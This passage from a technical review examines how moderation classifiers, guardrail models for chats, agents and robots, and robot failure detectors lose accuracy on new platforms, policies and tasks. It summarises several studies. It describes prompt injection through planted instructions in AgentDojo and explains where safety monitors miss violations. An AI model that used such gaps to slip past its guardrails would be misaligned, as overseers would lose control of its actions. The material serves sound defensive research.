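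The team also gave these prompts to larger models without any labelled examples (zero-shot). The fine-tuned Mistral models matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of comments on average, compared with 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. They caught 77.7% of the removed comments, while GPT-4o caught 44.7%. The gain in accuracy was 21 percentage points in r/anime and 20 in r/askscience, but only 3 in r/movies. In r/askscience, GPT-4o caught only 13% of the removed comments, even though the prompt contained the rules. Many of those comments were presumably jokes or poor answers that would be acceptable elsewhere.

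Zhan and colleagues then tested every community's classifier on the other 14 communities. They discuss three targets in detail:

| Target community | Best classifier trained there | Best borrowed classifier | Average borrowed classifier | GPT-4o, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/IAmA | 79.6% | 75% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| r/askscience | 74.5% | 65% | 58% | 54.1% |
| r/movies | 85.0% | 80% | 68.6% | 79.8% |

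The average borrowed classifier was about 16 points less accurate than the best one trained in the community, and it was worse than GPT-4o in two of the three communities. Zhan and colleagues emphasise that the best borrowed classifiers matched or beat the large models, but a new community would first have to find out which ones those are.

Finding a good source community is difficult without labelled comments from the target. The best source for r/askscience was r/science or r/history, as might be expected, but for r/movies it was r/aww, a forum for cute animal pictures, or r/nba, a basketball forum. The team tested whether similar size, descriptions or rules predicted a good transfer. Only 4 of 135 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly 7 expected by chance at the 5% level. Classifiers from r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies transferred best overall, with average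 accuracies of 64.6–67.8% in other communities.

The study probably understates how well the borrowed classifiers can transfer, because they received the rules of the community they came from, while GPT-4o received the rules of the target community. A new community with written rules could give them to a borrowed classifier, although the study does not show how much this would help.

Some communities lose little by using a classifier trained elsewhere. In r/AskReddit, classifiers from ten other communities outperformed the local Llama classifier, which was right only 54.5% of the time. The moderators' decisions there may be hard to predict from the text. Moderators also make mistakes. In r/changemyview, they had removed comments in the training data that were nearly identical to ones they left up in the test data, so a classifier that consistently applied the rule was marked wrong.

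All these accuracies come from test sets in which half the comments had been removed. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular communities are antisocial. If 5% of comments were harmful, only about 16% of Mistral's flags would be correct, even in the community where it was trained, given its average recall of 78% and false-positive rate of roughly 22%. GPT-4o's figure would be about the same, because it flags fewer harmless comments but also misses more harmful ones.

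### A toxicity classifier in advertising

Advertisers use moderation for brand safety, which means keeping adverts away from unsuitable content such as hate speech and obscenity, but also from subjects such as crime and illegal drugs. Korotkova and Chung (2023), in *Beyond Toxic*, tested whether classifiers trained on public toxicity datasets could do this task. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three datasets and applied each classifier to 37,352 English video captions from a customer's social media platform.

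| Training data | F1 on its own test data | F1 on the video captions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 69.1 | 13.5 |
| Tweets | 99.5 | 18.9 |

The captions contained 6,534 positive cases, or 17.5%. A program that flagged every caption would have an F1 of about 30, higher than any of the three classifiers achieved.

The Wikipedia classifier's F1 on the tweets was 89.7, slightly below the score of about 91 that flagging every tweet would give, because 83% of the test tweets were labeled harmful. F1 can therefore make a drop in performance look small when harmful posts are more common in the target dataset than in the source dataset.

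Part of the loss in advertising came from the wider definition of harm. When Korotkova and Chung kept only the safe captions and those labelled as hate speech or obscenity, F1 scores rose to between 19.9 and 28.0, still far below the scores on the original datasets. This comparison probably understates the effect of the definition, because removing the other harmful captions also made positives rarer, which tends to lower F1. Many captions were short strings of hashtags and fandom names, very different from a Wikipedia discussion. Training on all three datasets together gave an F1 of 16.2, or 20.3 when the team balanced the datasets and classes. The study tested one small model on one private advertising dataset, so other advertising data could give better results.

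### Training on several platforms at once

A developer who doesn't know where a classifier will be used can train it on several platforms, hoping that it learns what they have in common. The simple method is to pool all the posts and minimise the average error, but a classifier can do this by learning separate patterns for each platform. *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2022) proposes SCL-Fish, which favours changes to the model that help on all the training platforms.

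The idea depends on gradients. The gradient G₁ gives the direction in which a change to the model's weights would increase its error on platform 1 fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the dot product G₁ · G₂ is positive, a small step that reduces the error on platform 1 also reduces it on platform 2. The ideal objective is therefore

average error − γ × (average of Gᵢ · Gⱼ over pairs of platforms),

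where γ sets how much agreement between platforms counts. Optimising this directly is expensive because it requires second derivatives. An earlier algorithm called Fish approximates it, and SCL-Fish adds a final step:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Train the copy on a small batch from each platform in turn.
3. Move the original model's weights a small part of the way towards the copy's.
4. Update the original again with a contrastive loss, using the posts from all platforms.

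In step 2, each batch changes a copy that has already adjusted to the platforms before it. For small steps, this sequence has an effect that ordinary averaging lacks: it pushes the weights towards a region where the platforms' gradients agree. The contrastive loss in step 4 compares the representations f(x) of pairs of posts. For a post xᵢ and another post xⱼ with the same label, it is

−log [ exp(f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(f(xᵢ) · f(xₖ) / τ) ],

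where k runs over the other posts and τ is a constant, set to 0.05. The loss is small when abusive posts from different platforms have similar representations and harmless posts lie elsewhere.

Khondaker and colleagues trained BERT models on posts from Wikipedia, Twitter, and Facebook and YouTube, and tested them on eight other datasets, including comments from Fox News and conversations with chatbots.

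| | Pooling | Pooling + contrastive loss | Fish | SCL-Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, training platforms | 90.8 | 90.1 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| Macro-F1, eight other datasets | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| F1 for abuse, eight other datasets | 59.9 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

SCL-Fish scored 0.7 points higher than pooling on macro-F1 and 1.7 points higher on F1 for the abusive class, but its macro-F1 on the training platforms was 1.6 points lower. These are averages of three runs, reported without any measure of variation, so the macro-F1 gain could be chance. The gain is 0.8 points without the dataset from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, one of the eight, which also served as the validation set. Macro-F1 rose from 62.6 to 64.3 on Fox News comments but fell from 59.1 to 57.4 on Gab.

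The gap of about 26 points between the training platforms and the other datasets is far larger than the gain. Khondaker and colleagues stress that macro-F1 scores were below 56 even on a dataset from Twitter and Facebook, two of the training platforms. That example is doubtful because the test may have included posts in other languages, which would lower an English classifier's scores. The dataset has 18,331 posts, but the researchers describe its source, which covers several Indo-European languages, as containing about 7,000 in English.

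### Checks before adopting an existing classifier

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues recommend first checking how annotators labelled a classifier's training data, because the classifier's name does not reliably indicate what it detects. Their evidence comes from new annotations that imitate the training data of three popular classifiers, including Perspective API. Crowdworkers could take part only if they agreed with the classifiers on three sample comments, but their agreement on each of the three labels was still below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Social scientists usually require 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

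In their decision tree, a new user first checks whether the definition of harm names something visible in the comment itself, such as a threat or an insult aimed at a group, and whether it matches what the user wants to detect. If the match is only partial, the user should find out whether the classifier can be adjusted. For example, a user could reweight Perspective API's scores for insults and threats when labelling data for a new model. If the classifier can't be adjusted, they recommend reusing it only when the user mainly wants to find insults or name-calling, which predicted all three labels in their data.

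The remaining checks concern the annotators' instructions: whether they included the definition, whether the definition contained vague terms, and whether anyone explained how to apply those terms. The developers of one widely reused classifier for offensive language never defined "offensive" for their annotators. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity uses a vague term, leaving the discussion, but Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a study in which tweets that Perspective scored as toxic attracted more replies than others. They advise choosing another classifier if nobody can establish how the annotators interpreted such a phrase.

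Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the decision tree, and it includes no test on labelled posts from the target platform. In the advertising study, classifiers for toxic language did badly even on captions labelled as hate speech or obscenity, the categories closest to their training data. Testing the classifiers on a few hundred labelled captions would have revealed this before anyone relied on them.

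## Guardrail models used in new products

A product team that adopts a guardrail model has its own content policy, and it may want the guardrail to check the actions of an AI agent or a robot instead of chat messages. If the guardrail then scores badly, it may be unable to judge the new material, its definition of harm may differ from the product's, or its threshold may be in the wrong place. The cause matters because a threshold is easy to change, while teaching a model to handle a new kind of input takes new training data. Few published tests separate the three causes directly, but the details of a test often suggest which is more likely.

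### A games platform with its own rules

To build RobloxGuard-Eval, Roblox staff tried to provoke a language model into breaking the company's rules, and three policy experts labelled each reply. Of the 2,872 replies, 1,980 break no rule, and the other 892 fall into 22 categories. Some would count as violations on almost any platform, such as 90 cases of terrorism and violent extremism and 85 of hate speech. Others reflect Roblox's own standards, such as 81 replies that concern political figures, 67 that direct users off the platform and 50 that contain profanity. The commercial rules have hardly any examples (five for soliciting donations and two for paid random items), so the set cannot measure how well a guardrail enforces them.

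Nandwana and colleagues compared their model, Roblox Guard 1.0, with five existing guardrails and with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. The table gives F1 scores on their benchmark and two public ones.

| | BeaverTails | OpenAI's moderation set | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8 | 82.1 | 55.5 |
| BingoGuard | 86.4 | 77.9 | 25.9 |
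| NemoGuard | 77.6 | 77.0 | 23.6 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 72.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 3.5 |

Four of the five existing guardrails had F1 scores below 30. Flagging every reply would have scored 47, because 31% of the replies are violations. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5, which means it caught at most about 6% of the violations.

Unusual categories cannot explain a score that low, because Llama Guard would have found 397 of the 892 violations (45%) if it had caught only the cases of terrorism, hate speech, threats, gore, self-harm, child exploitation and illegal goods. Roblox may apply much stricter rules within these categories than Llama Guard does. The test format may also have contributed. Nandwana and colleagues write that they supplied a list of categories with each conversation, but they do not say whether the rival guardrails received Roblox's list or the list each was trained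 on.

GPT-4o's score of 66.3 suggests that a capable general model can apply most of the rules without special training as a guardrail. The definition of harm therefore more likely caused the low scores than an inability to understand the replies, although GPT-4o is also far more capable than the guardrails. The paper reports no AUROC, so the effect of a lower threshold is unknown.

Roblox Guard receives the category definitions in its prompt, like other classifiers that read a written content policy. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 384,233 examples. They kept each dataset's own categories and definitions instead of merging them into one list, so that the model would learn to follow whichever definitions it was given. About two thirds of the examples include reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The developers also varied the order of the reasoning, verdict and category between examples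 so that the model would not depend on one output format.

Slightly more than half of Roblox Guard's training examples come from three public datasets. The other 173,831 are synthetic. The team gave one language model Roblox's content policy and used it to generate prompts likely to produce violations. Three other models generated responses, and further models labelled the results. The team then retrained Roblox Guard, leaving out a different component each time.

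| Version | RobloxGuard-Eval | OpenAI's moderation set | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 79.6 | 70.3 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| No synthetic data | 20.3 | 49.2 | no valid output | 77.1 |
| No written reasoning | 82.3 | 67.0 | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| One fixed order | 80.7 | 71.3 | 84.2 | 83.4 |

On Roblox's benchmark, almost all of the advantage comes from the synthetic data. Without it, the model scored about as badly as the other guardrails, even though it had trained on three sets of definitions. The written reasoning and the reordering slightly lowered the score on this benchmark but raised it by a few points on some of the public ones. Part of the loss without synthetic data may come from having 45% fewer training examples. The score also fell on OpenAI's set, where Roblox's rules do not apply, which supports this explanation.

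Nandwana and colleagues describe the result as strong performance without task-specific tuning. That is hard to accept because they generated nearly half of the training data from the same rules that the benchmark is based on. Roblox also wrote the benchmark, its experts labelled it, and its model scored highest. On OpenAI's set, Roblox Guard came last of the seven. RobloxGuard-Eval is good evidence that existing guardrails fit Roblox badly, but it doesn't show that Roblox Guard would fit another company's rules.

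### Guardrails for chats on the records of AI agents

An AI agent works by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and its record of a single task can run to thousands of words. The harm may lie in one step, such as when an agent summarising customer complaints emails the whole customer file to an outside address. Guardrails built for chats have been trained on few such records, and *UniGuard* reports how several of them performed on three benchmarks. ATBench contains complete agent records, which the guardrail has to label as safe or unsafe. PolicyGuardBench pairs each record with a written rule, and the guardrail has to judge whether the agent broke it. DynaBench sets the same task for conversations, with rules that change from one example to the next.

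| Model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | chats | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | chats | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | chats | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | agent records with rules | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | general use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

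The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has F1 scores of 66–86 on eight ordinary benchmarks of prompts and replies. It scored 9.83 on ATBench and 4.26 on PolicyGuardBench. A version almost seven times as large did no better on ATBench, so small size is not the main problem.

PolicyGuard is an exception. It had the best score on agent records that came with a rule, but it failed on ATBench, which has no rule to check. It can evidently read agent records, so it seems to have failed because it learned a different task from the one ATBench tests.

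UniGuard is the small Qwen3Guard model, further trained on 1,000 safety cases from public datasets. A language model rewrote each case as a conversation, a record of one agent, and a record of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 examples, with safe and unsafe versions. For instance, a request for someone's private data might become an agent record with a tool call that discloses the data.

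The training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss, and the second is a contrastive loss of the same form as the one in SCL-Fish, the method for training on several platforms at once. SCL-Fish pulls together the representations of any two posts with the same label, while this loss does so only for versions of the same case with the same label and treats an unsafe example from a different case as a contrast. The network can lower this loss by ignoring the format and representing what happened.

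The third loss compares the model's confidence on each version of a case with the average probability the model gives to the correct label in the other versions. It penalizes confidence above that average twice as heavily as confidence below it, because an overconfident guardrail lets harmful actions through without review.

Together, these losses raised average F1 on the three benchmarks from 23.6 to 68.7. Training on the same examples with the classification loss alone raised it to 55.7, accounting for 32 of the 45 points gained. Adding the contrastive loss brought the average to 69.2. Adding the confidence loss to those two left the average almost unchanged, but adding it to the classification loss alone reduced the average to 48.2. The base model mainly lacked experience with the new formats, and training on a thousand cases was enough to correct much of that. Versions with 4 and 8 billion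 parameters gained about one point at most.

An F1 of 66 on ATBench may be a modest result. If half of the records were unsafe, a program that flagged every record would score 67, and *UniGuard*'s description of the benchmark does not give the actual share. The training data are also entirely synthetic. *UniGuard* limits its claim to new formats and written rules, and does not extend it to new kinds of harm or new tools.

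On the eight benchmarks of ordinary chat prompts and replies, the extra training lowered F1 by only 0.35 points on average, and by one point at most.

A separate experiment tested whether a confidence threshold still works after the change of format. The guardrail decided alone when its confidence was above the threshold and otherwise passed the case to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the guardrail decided at least 80% of cases in their development data. On the three new benchmarks, a version trained without the confidence loss decided only 34–42% of cases, leaving most for review. The full model, trained with that loss, decided 73–78%. Its F1 on the cases it decided was lower, at 67–82 compared with 80–88, because the other version had decided only the easiest ones. The confidence loss therefore made the threshold transfer better to new benchmarks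 but did not make the classifier better at recognising harm.

### Instructions that depend on who gave them

A guardrail that can process a new product's actions can still miss violations if the product counts different things as violations. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of proposed agent actions. The first contained 60 labelled tool calls, covering areas such as privacy, spending limits and destructive commands. The guardrail flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable calls. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the violations and 10% of the acceptable instructions in this set.

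The labels are a better explanation for this result than the threshold. The false-positive rate hardly changed, so the threshold had not become too strict or too lax for harmless material. Ray labelled AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as acceptable and its 35 planted goals as violations, and gave the classifier only the text of each instruction, without the preceding events. A request to send money to a certain account could belong to either group, depending on who wrote it. Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful content, which a request for an unauthorised payment may not contain.

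Other models struggled with the same instructions. Ray scored 23 other models on this set, and their AUROC ranged from 66% to 86%. A panel of models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels. Ray takes this as a sign that the labels did not match the task the models were given, but does not rule out a shared blind spot. The sample is also small. Llama Guard caught about 19 of 35 planted goals, which is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 70%, all below the 85% on the first set.

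### An unfamiliar email service

Some guardrails can ask the user about an action instead of allowing or blocking it. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to review each action of a workplace agent and execute it, ask the user or refuse. The training data came from public benchmarks and from eight real applications that the researchers ran on their own machines, including a code host, a password manager and a health records system. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They kept a ninth application, an email service, out of training.

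| | Familiar data | Email service |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.02% | 85.35% |
| Harmful actions refused | 92.68% | 93.55% |
| Acceptable actions that led to a needless question | 5.05% | 16.49% |
| Doubtful actions executed without a question | 4.96% | 7.69% |

The model refused harmful actions as reliably as before, but it interrupted users about three times as often over acceptable ones. A badly placed threshold could cause much of this. If refusal is not the most probable decision, the system computes

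q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

and executes the action if q is at least 0.68. When Chen and colleagues looked for the best threshold on single applications, they found 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. One threshold was thus already a compromise among applications in the training data. A lower one for email would remove some of the needless questions, at the price of executing more actions that called for one.

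The fall in accuracy may understate how much Safety Sentry's performance suffered on the email service. Chen and colleagues also tested six general models on both sets without fine-tuning them for the task, and the two strongest did better on the email service than on the familiar data. GPT-5.5 rose from 69.8% to 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 72.7% to 80.8%. Of the four small models, one improved, one stayed level, one slipped slightly, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 44.9% to 31.3%, so the email test may be easier only for capable models. Safety Sentry's lead over Opus shrank from 18 points to less than 5, which suggests that most of the lead depended on the test data resembling Safety Sentry's training data.

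The email figures also need some caution. All the published accuracies fit a test of 198 steps, which implies a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The rates of needless questions do not fit a single set of cases, although the models should have been tested on the same acceptable actions. Safety Sentry's 16.49% corresponds to 16 of 97 such actions, while another model's 39.74% corresponds to 31 of 78.

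### Short reasoning in many languages

The largest drop in performance on an unchanged task comes from PAN 2026, a text analysis competition. One of its tasks was to decide whether the reasoning a language model wrote in answer to a question was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained on many languages, for this task. The model's macro-F1 was 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the competition's test set. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common.

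The validation data resembled the training data, in which the reasoning was 8,000–12,000 characters long and all in one language. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. The scores of simpler classifiers fell less between validation and test. One that used word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500, and one that combined decision trees over 28 hand-made features fell from 0.502 to 0.362. A team that chose its classifier by validation score would have picked XLM-RoBERTa, which scored lower on the test set than the word-frequency classifier.

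Condrey attributes such losses to features that are common in the training data but absent from the data classifiers see later. The measurements come from a companion task, detecting machine-written solutions, in which the phrase "Final Answer:" appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and none of the test texts. A classifier that relied on the phrase therefore lost that signal in testing.

For the safety task, Condrey replaced the trained classifier with two narrower checks. A large language model judged whether the user's question was harmful, and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages checked whether the reasoning contained a refusal. The system marked a text as safe if the question was harmless or the reasoning contained a refusal. This method scored 0.640 on the test set. Combining it with further model verdicts raised the score to 0.660, which placed third among seven teams. The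 winner scored 0.75.

These results show that the test texts contained enough information for a classifier to do much better than 0.448. XLM-RoBERTa had probably learned cues that held only for long texts in the training language. Its threshold may have contributed, but how much is unknown without an AUROC or the scores themselves. Nothing in Condrey's account suggests that the definition of unsafe reasoning changed.

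### Harmless words and physical hazards

Robots can receive commands that are harmless as text but dangerous in their surroundings, a problem text guardrails rarely face. For example, "Toast the sandwich" is dangerous if the sandwich is still in flammable wrapping. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbodyGuard, a benchmark of 942 household scenarios, each with a command and a written description of the surroundings. Slightly more than half of the commands are openly malicious. The others sound ordinary but involve a hazard that the robot has to notice.

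GPT-4o generated about 4,000 candidate scenarios, an automatic planner discarded those that could not be carried out, and two experts reviewed the rest. The expected answer to a malicious command is to refuse it, while the expected answer to the sandwich command is to accept it and remove the wrapping first. A guardrail that can only allow or block cannot give a fully correct answer to the sandwich command.

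Son and colleagues tested 13 language models as planners, not as guardrails. Each model had to judge whether to refuse a command and, separately, had to write a plan in a formal language. A simulator then checked the plan for missing safety steps, actions in the wrong order and misused objects. The models often refused openly malicious commands but had trouble with hidden hazards. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a complete, working plan only 44.7% of the time.

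These failures look like a lack of ability, since the scene description mentions the flammable wrapping and hardly anyone would dispute that it is a fire risk. However, some of the failed plans may have contained mistakes in the formal language, so 44.7% is not a pure measure of safety. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

A kitchen robot has to find hazards in its camera image. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail that takes an image and a proposed action, decides whether the action is risky and describes the hazard. Their standard example is a plant on a windowsill above a power strip. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant afterwards. The dataset includes all three kinds of case, as well as scenes with several hazards. A guardrail that receives only the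 text "water the plant" cannot distinguish the risky watering from the safe one, whatever its threshold or definition of harm.

The training set has 15,100 pairs of images and actions, and a generative model made all the images. For the final test, the researchers prepared 329 real-world images in homes, laboratories and other places. Choi and colleagues knew of no earlier guardrail for robots that act in the physical world, so they compared theirs with general vision-language models. These are some of the open ones, with accuracy in per cent:

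| Model | Risky or not, real images | Risky or not, generated images | Hazard named, real images | Hazard named, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 47.2 | 59.4 | 5.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 45.3 | 65.3 | 16.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 49.7 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 49.5 | 71.3 | 26.7 | 51.2 |

On the real images, none of the 11 open models reached 50% accuracy at deciding whether an action was risky, which is no better than guessing on a set with similar numbers of risky and safe cases. A model that called nearly everything dangerous would score about the same, and a different threshold could improve its accuracy. But changing the threshold would not help the models identify the hazard, which they failed to do in at least 73% of cases.

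Choi and colleagues report that their models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised fewer false alarms. They did not retrain the part of the network that processes images. In preliminary tests, retraining it had produced effective risk detection but made the descriptions of hazards worse.

Most of the models in the table did 12–22 points worse on the real images than on the generated ones, even though none had trained on Choi and colleagues' generated images. Choi and colleagues devised the real scenes separately, so the gap may arise because those scenes are harder, not because they are photographs. Measuring the effect of image type would require the same scenes in both forms. The study also tests only the move from generated images to photographs. A site that screens AI-generated pictures with a classifier trained on photographs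 makes the opposite move, and its drop in performance could be quite different.

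## Robot failure detectors on new tasks and control models

VLA models fail much more often on new tasks, so a failure detector has to work on those too. Researchers trained and tested most earlier detectors on a single task. *SAFE* tests whether one detector can learn from some tasks and then detect failures in others.

### From hidden features to an alarm

SAFE-MLP, the simpler of the paper's two detectors, runs alongside the control policy and repeats four steps:

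1. The detector combines the feature vectors from the VLA model's last layer into one vector eₜ, for example by averaging them.
2. A network g with two layers turns eₜ into a single number, and a sigmoid function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. The detector adds this value to those from all earlier steps, so the failure score is sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).
4. If sₜ exceeds a threshold δₜ, which changes over time, the detector raises an alarm.

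SAFE-LSTM replaces steps 2 and 3 with an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier timesteps and directly outputs a score between 0 and 1.

The training data are recorded attempts, each with a label yᵢ that is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. For SAFE-MLP, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [ yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ ].

The score after t steps cannot exceed t, so the first term pushes the scores of failed attempts towards their maximum and the second pushes those of successful attempts towards zero. SAFE-LSTM uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over all steps:

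L = −Σᵢ Σₜ [ yᵢ log sₜ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sₜ) ].

Nobody has to mark when a failure began, but both losses raise the score from the first step of a failed attempt, even if the robot made no mistake until halfway through.

The researchers tested the detectors on three VLA models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark, has ten long household tasks with 50 attempts each. The researchers picked three tasks at random as unseen, trained the detectors on 60% of the attempts at the other seven, and used the remaining 40% to measure performance on seen tasks. In SimplerEnv, a second simulator, they trained the detectors on three tasks and tested them on a fourth for each of two robots. They repeated each experiment with three different splits.

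The LIBERO simulator ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC.

### Losses on unseen tasks

The table shows average AUROC in per cent. The last three detectors use the same hidden features but measure their similarity to features from earlier attempts.

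| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real robot, seen | Real robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Cosine distance to nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| LogpZO (learned density) | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP lost 3.4 points on unseen tasks, SAFE-LSTM lost 5.2, and Mahalanobis distance lost 12.8. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the centre of a set of data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction.

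A detector that flags anything unfamiliar has a problem with new tasks, because even successful attempts at them are unfamiliar. A threshold set on the old tasks may flag every attempt. AUROC can also fall, because some new tasks are less familiar than others. For example, if the detector was trained only on the robot moving pots, a successful attempt to fold a cloth may get a higher unfamiliarity score than a failed attempt to move a bowl.

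The distance methods in the table subtract the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes, so novelty alone does not produce a high score. But on a new task both distances can be large, mostly because the objects and scene are new, and a small difference between two large distances is unreliable. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem when they projected OpenVLA's hidden features onto two dimensions and saw that successful and failed attempts were poorly separated. A network trained on successes and failures from several tasks can learn to ignore features that mainly identify the task.

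The evidence for this advantage is weaker than it appears from the averages. Most of the drop in AUROC for Mahalanobis distance comes from SimplerEnv, where it fell from 88.4% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points across the splits. On the three LIBERO tests, the average drop was 5.3 points for Mahalanobis distance, 3.0 for SAFE-MLP and 4.1 for SAFE-LSTM.

Some scores were higher on unseen tasks. With OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP rose from 72.7% to 73.5% and SAFE-LSTM from 70.2% to 72.5%. The detectors are unlikely to work better on tasks they have never encountered, so the unseen tasks in these splits were probably easier to judge. SAFE-MLP's standard deviations on unseen tasks ranged from 5 to 12 points, so the one-point difference between the two SAFE detectors means little, and even SAFE-MLP's average loss of 3.4 points could be partly chance.

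The losses on a real robot were much larger. The researchers ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or pressing a button. They held out three tasks in each of five splits. SAFE-MLP scored 22.6 points lower on the unseen tasks than on the seen ones. The cosine and Mahalanobis methods lost about as much, so SAFE-MLP did best on the unseen tasks only because it had scored higher on the seen tasks. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more diverse and that their failures had less in common.

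Differences in the control policies' training may also have contributed. In LIBERO, the unseen tasks were new only to the detector, because developers had already fine-tuned the control policies on that benchmark. On the Franka arm, the researchers used π0-FAST without collecting any demonstrations of the 13 tasks, so its hidden features may have been less informative. The Franka test is closer to how someone would use a robot on a new task, so 64% is a more realistic figure than 78%.

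### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A working robot also needs a threshold, which conformal prediction sets from held-out successful attempts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use a simple version with one fixed threshold:

1. Set aside n successful attempts that the detector has not trained on, and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose α, the acceptable rate of false alarms.
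3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 successes and α = 0.15, the threshold is the 85th lowest score. A new successful attempt brings the number of scores to 100. If the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, it exceeds the threshold only when it ranks between 86 and 100, which happens 15% of the time. This holds for any score distribution and any detector quality. For α = 0.01, the method needs at least 99 successes, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

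SAFE needs a threshold that changes over time because SAFE-MLP's score can only rise, even when the robot is doing well. The threshold at time t is δₜ = μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at that time. The margin hₜ has to be wide enough that, with probability 1 − α, the score of a new successful attempt stays below the threshold for the whole attempt.

Both versions assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and new attempts is equally likely. This is reasonable if all the attempts come from the same tasks and are sampled in the same way. If the calibration attempts involve pots and the new ones involve cloth, the new scores may all be higher. The detector could then flag every successful attempt while its nominal false-alarm rate was still 15%, and the calibration data would not reveal the problem.

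*SAFE* reports that, on unseen tasks, the share of successful attempts without an alarm was close to the nominal rate of 1 − α on two of the five benchmarks but below it on the other three, including the real robot. None of the rival methods kept to the nominal rate on all five either.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so a detector with random scores can satisfy it. The false alarm rate is also averaged over tasks. If ten tasks are equally common and α is 10%, the detector may flag every success at one task and none at the other nine and still meet the guarantee.

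### Labelling the moment of failure

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tries to correct SAFE's practice of labelling a whole attempt as a failure. A person reviews the recording and marks when the robot first clearly deviates from the task and, if it recovers, when it does so. This labelling is slow, so the method reduces the work in two steps.

First, the detector trains on rough labels that a program computes from the robot's planned movements. The label is higher when consecutive plans differ, and also depends on how large the movements are. The program then selects the attempts about which the detector is least certain, and a person labels only those. Uncertainty at each step is the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of failure, and is highest at p = 0.5. The labelling budget was 15% of the attempts at seen tasks, or at most 23 attempts for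 each control policy.

Ma and colleagues also used a harder split of LIBERO-10, with three seen tasks and seven unseen ones. These are the AUROC scores for judging whole attempts:

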